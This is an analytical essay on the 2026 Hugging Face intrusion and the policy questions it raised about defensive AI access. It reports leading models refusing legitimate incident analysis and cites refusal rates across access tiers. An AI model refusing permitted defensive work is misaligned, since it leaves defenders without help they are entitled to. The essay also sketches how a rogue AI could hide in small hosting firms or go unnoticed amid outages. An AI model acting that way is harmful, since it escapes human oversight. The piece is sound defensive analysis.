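After Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion, its team had to work out what more than 17,000 logged actions had done. To use an AI model for this, the team had to give it real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the servers directing the attack. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the models' guardrails did not distinguish between reverse-engineering an attack program and launching one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours.

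Hugging Face used this analysis to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, extract clues that could identify the same intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. Some press reports also credit GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, including Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* and Sherman's (2026) *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. But Hugging Face credited the detection to unnamed language models that sort its security alerts, and mentioned GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* distinguishes the detection from the analysis.

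The incident is therefore evidence that guardrails can hinder an investigation, but not that they delay detection. According to noze, detection was slow because Hugging Face's system did not rank the alerts as urgent enough for anyone to piece them together while the attack was running. A model with fewer guardrails would not necessarily have helped with that.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have also met high refusal rates across the leading models. One security specialist told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the guardrails on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work. Buyers of security products may not anticipate such refusals. 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* reports that the product that failed Hugging Face was a commercial security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code.

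Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attack data and stolen credentials also never left its machines. But not everyone can do this. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, which take up at least 372 gigabytes at four bits each. The model is a quarter of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro but still far too big for an ordinary office computer. A commenter on Hugging Face's announcement thought four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines would be enough. A medium-sized company could afford those, but it would also need someone to have set them up before the attack.

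### The open-weight dispute

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. His co-founder Thomas Wolf considers unrestricted open-weight models vital for defence, according to The Stack. In a September Financial Times article, which 鲍 summarises, Wolf called for open-weight models to be designed for defence and widely deployed before the next attack. He also wanted developers to share their safety research so they could learn from each other's mistakes.

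Hugging Face was more cautious in its own announcement. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. This is a good argument for tasks that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 already does well, since an attacker refused by Claude can use GLM-5.2 instead. It is much weaker for tasks that only the leading models can do, because guardrails on those models withhold help that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere.

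The main objection to open weights is that attackers can download them too. A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it and close their accounts, but someone running an open-weight model can remove its protections permanently, and the developer cannot take the model back. Keeping weights secret does not prevent every attack, since the Hugging Face attack in July came from closed models. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected that attack as unsafe, but it had left them off for the hacking test. Keeping the weights secret did let OpenAI switch the models off.

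Whether releasing a model helps on balance depends on how many attacks it adds and how many it helps to stop. Suppose that without the release there would be 100 attacks and 30 per cent would succeed. If the release helps defenders cut the success rate to 20 per cent but raises the number of attacks to 140, successful attacks fall from 30 to 28. With 160 attacks, they rise to 32. In this example, the release does more harm than good if it increases the number of attacks by more than half. For a rogue AI, the increase would include cases where people running the open model accidentally lose control of it.

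Most of the participants have money at stake. Hugging Face's business is built on open models, and 鲍 reported in August that Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on, was buying the company for $12.9 billion. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls the whole discussion extremely opportunistic. These interests are a reason to examine each side's claims carefully, but they do not make either side wrong.

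Sherman draws a narrower conclusion from the incident. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but argues that an American ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for assessing the risk of each release in tiers, based on the model's abilities and current conditions. But a release is permanent, and during a moderate takeoff conditions may change within months. A model that was safe to publish when defenders had much better tools could become more dangerous if they lost that advantage.

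### Vetted access

Developers can instead check the identities of selected defenders and give them models or functions withheld from the public. Anthropic began doing this on a large scale in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

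The first partners were large American organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, many of them in energy, water and health care, according to Tolomia (2026). The countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners protects many people with few approvals, but a rogue AI looking for somewhere to hide might prefer a small hosting company that nobody considered important.

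OpenAI also started with a few countries. DigitalToday reports that South Korea and Japan joined OpenAI's programme for governments after the United States and Canada. By late June, OpenAI also listed partnerships with Australia, France, Germany, Poland and European Union institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). None of the countries named in these reports is in Africa or Latin America, though the reports do not name all of Anthropic's countries.

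Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access since the July intrusion. On 10 August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for work that involves attacking systems with permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its public models can block legitimate defence, and says the Blue tier removes them.

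OpenAI tested the tiers with requests for advanced hacking, such as getting around a login or gaining administrator rights. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them. The same model in the Blue tier completed only 2 per cent, because its training still led it to refuse, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier completed 95 per cent. But Hugging Face needed to understand an attack rather than carry one out, so these figures are a poor guide to how the Blue tier would have handled the company's logs.

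On 21 August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside a product that scans customers' software and suggests repairs, and announced that partners would add the model to their own security tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer than direct access because customers receive only results, such as suggested repairs, and cannot ask the model for an attack. The approach works well for routine jobs, but an investigator facing an unfamiliar rogue AI would probably need to ask questions the product's designers had not expected.

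In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of direct access. The table shows what it and OpenAI offered at the start of December, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and an OpenAI help page.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Target of two days for a decision |
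| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks, building attack tools | Target of two weeks, currently longer; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Normal guardrails on GPT-6.2 |
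| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Advanced testing and research on flaws | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

An independent researcher can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for defensive work with fewer refusals, but OpenAI offers this only on older models, such as GPT-6 Sol. A defender's size affects its access less than it did in April, at least for basic defensive work. Anthropic also now lets security companies apply to use its models on their customers' behalf, so a small organisation can hire an approved company.

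Nationality still matters, but the rules are vague. Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. These concerns are sensible for a company trying to keep attack tools from hostile states, but a defender in a country with an intrusive government might be refused for reasons outside its control, and a rogue AI might be running in that country.

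Vetted access is of little use to anyone who applies after an attack has begun. A two-day review would be too slow for an attack like the one at Hugging Face, where agents gained control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an administrator also has to switch access on for the right users or projects after approval. Access can also fail later. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing an approved account overnight in August. An organisation that relies on vetted access should therefore test it regularly and keep another model ready.

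Both companies warn that their models still refuse some requests from approved users. Anthropic normally keeps data from people in its programme so that it can look for misuse. This makes it easier to catch an attacker who has passed the vetting, but some defenders may be unwilling to send stolen passwords or patient records to an outside company during an incident.

### Dependence on one government

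A government can also cut off access that a developer wants to provide. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to the defenders in Project Glasswing three days earlier.

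According to Forlini, the government acted after receiving reports that somebody had bypassed Fable's guardrails against hacking. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The models were unavailable for about 19 days. The attack on Hugging Face came less than two weeks after they returned.

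Nineteen days without a model is 5.2 per cent of a year. If a defender had two suppliers whose interruptions were independent and equally long, both would be unavailable at once only 0.27 per cent of the time. But Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same government, which also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it was satisfied with the guardrails. Two American suppliers therefore offer less protection than this calculation suggests, particularly to foreign defenders.

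Nobody can remotely withdraw an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. Defenders would still depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new models and on their own governments to allow their use, but a change of policy would take away the next model rather than the one already running. The June order may have been justified, because if attackers could get past Fable's guardrails, leaving it available would have helped them as well as defenders. But the order cut off both groups at once, and during a rogue AI incident defenders might have no time to negotiate exceptions.

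### When an older model is good enough

GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to a Business Insider report that Forlini cites. It still helped investigators understand an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Understanding an attack from its records can be easier than devising it, but the same analysis might have failed against a more secretive attacker.

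More machines can make up for an older model when the work divides into many small parts. Suppose the best model would analyse a set of logs in three hours. An open-weight model four months behind would need 3.8 hours on the same hardware if the useful output of the best models doubles every year, but 48 hours if it doubles every month. Sixteen times as many machines could cut the 48 hours back to three. But if the open-weight model cannot recognise a new kind of attack, running more copies may only repeat the same mistake.

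Finding flaws before an attacker does is more demanding, and here a lag can actually help vetted defenders. Anthropic intended Glasswing to give them time to repair software before similar models reached attackers. About five months passed before GLM-5.3 showed comparable abilities. If finding a flaw takes f months, writing the repair r months and installing it i months, and open-weight models lag by L months, the software is exposed to attackers with open models for

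f + r + i − L

months, or not at all if the result is negative. With one month each to find and repair a flaw and a five-month lag, a bank that installs the repair within a month finishes two months early. A hospital that takes six months to install it is exposed for three months.

A rogue AI that begins as one of the leading developer's own models does not have to wait for the open-weight models to catch up. L is then zero, so the bank is exposed for three months and the hospital for eight.

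### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Installation time may now be the hardest part of this calculation to shorten. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker extra privileges. If the maintainers could check and repair ten a week, those alone would take more than 40 weeks. AI can also suggest repairs, but in Anthropic's scanning product a person must approve each one.

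Software repairs can also cause outages. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security repairs or other malfunctions, and that the race to fix flaws found by AI can cause new glitches. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Experts told The Straits Times that rushed repairs can fail because they change core systems. Patching is therefore a likely cause of some of the outages, but not necessarily all of them.

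The faster attackers move, the more reason defenders have to install software patches without testing them first, even though this causes more outages. Suppose a faulty patch would do a hospital 1 unit of harm and a break-in would do 10. Testing the patch for a week reduces the chance that it is faulty from 2 to 0.5 per cent, which lowers the expected harm by 0.015 units. If the chance of a break-in during that week is 0.1 per cent, waiting adds 0.01 units of expected harm, so the hospital should test first. If AI raises that chance to 0.3 per cent, waiting adds 0.03 units, and the hospital should install the patch immediately. Frequent outages would also make a rogue AI harder to notice, because staff might blame its first signs on another bad patch.

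The evidence on which organisations patch software late is mostly indirect. Anthropic says that volunteers and nonprofit foundations maintain many widely used open-source programs and may lack the staff or money to defend them. StateScoop describes an Anthropic programme for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments that have funding gaps. These accounts suggest which organisations are likely to patch late, but they don't measure the delays. The Slammer worm is firmer evidence that delays can be long, since the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months when the worm spread.

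The companies have begun to pay for some of this work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing, $35 million to open-source security and $15 million to the programme for state and local governments. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but a small hospital also needs someone to install the repairs, check that its equipment still works and undo them if it doesn't. OpenAI also partly funds Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers manage and fix the flaws that AI finds. That addresses the shortage more directly, though each organisation using the software still has to install the fixes.
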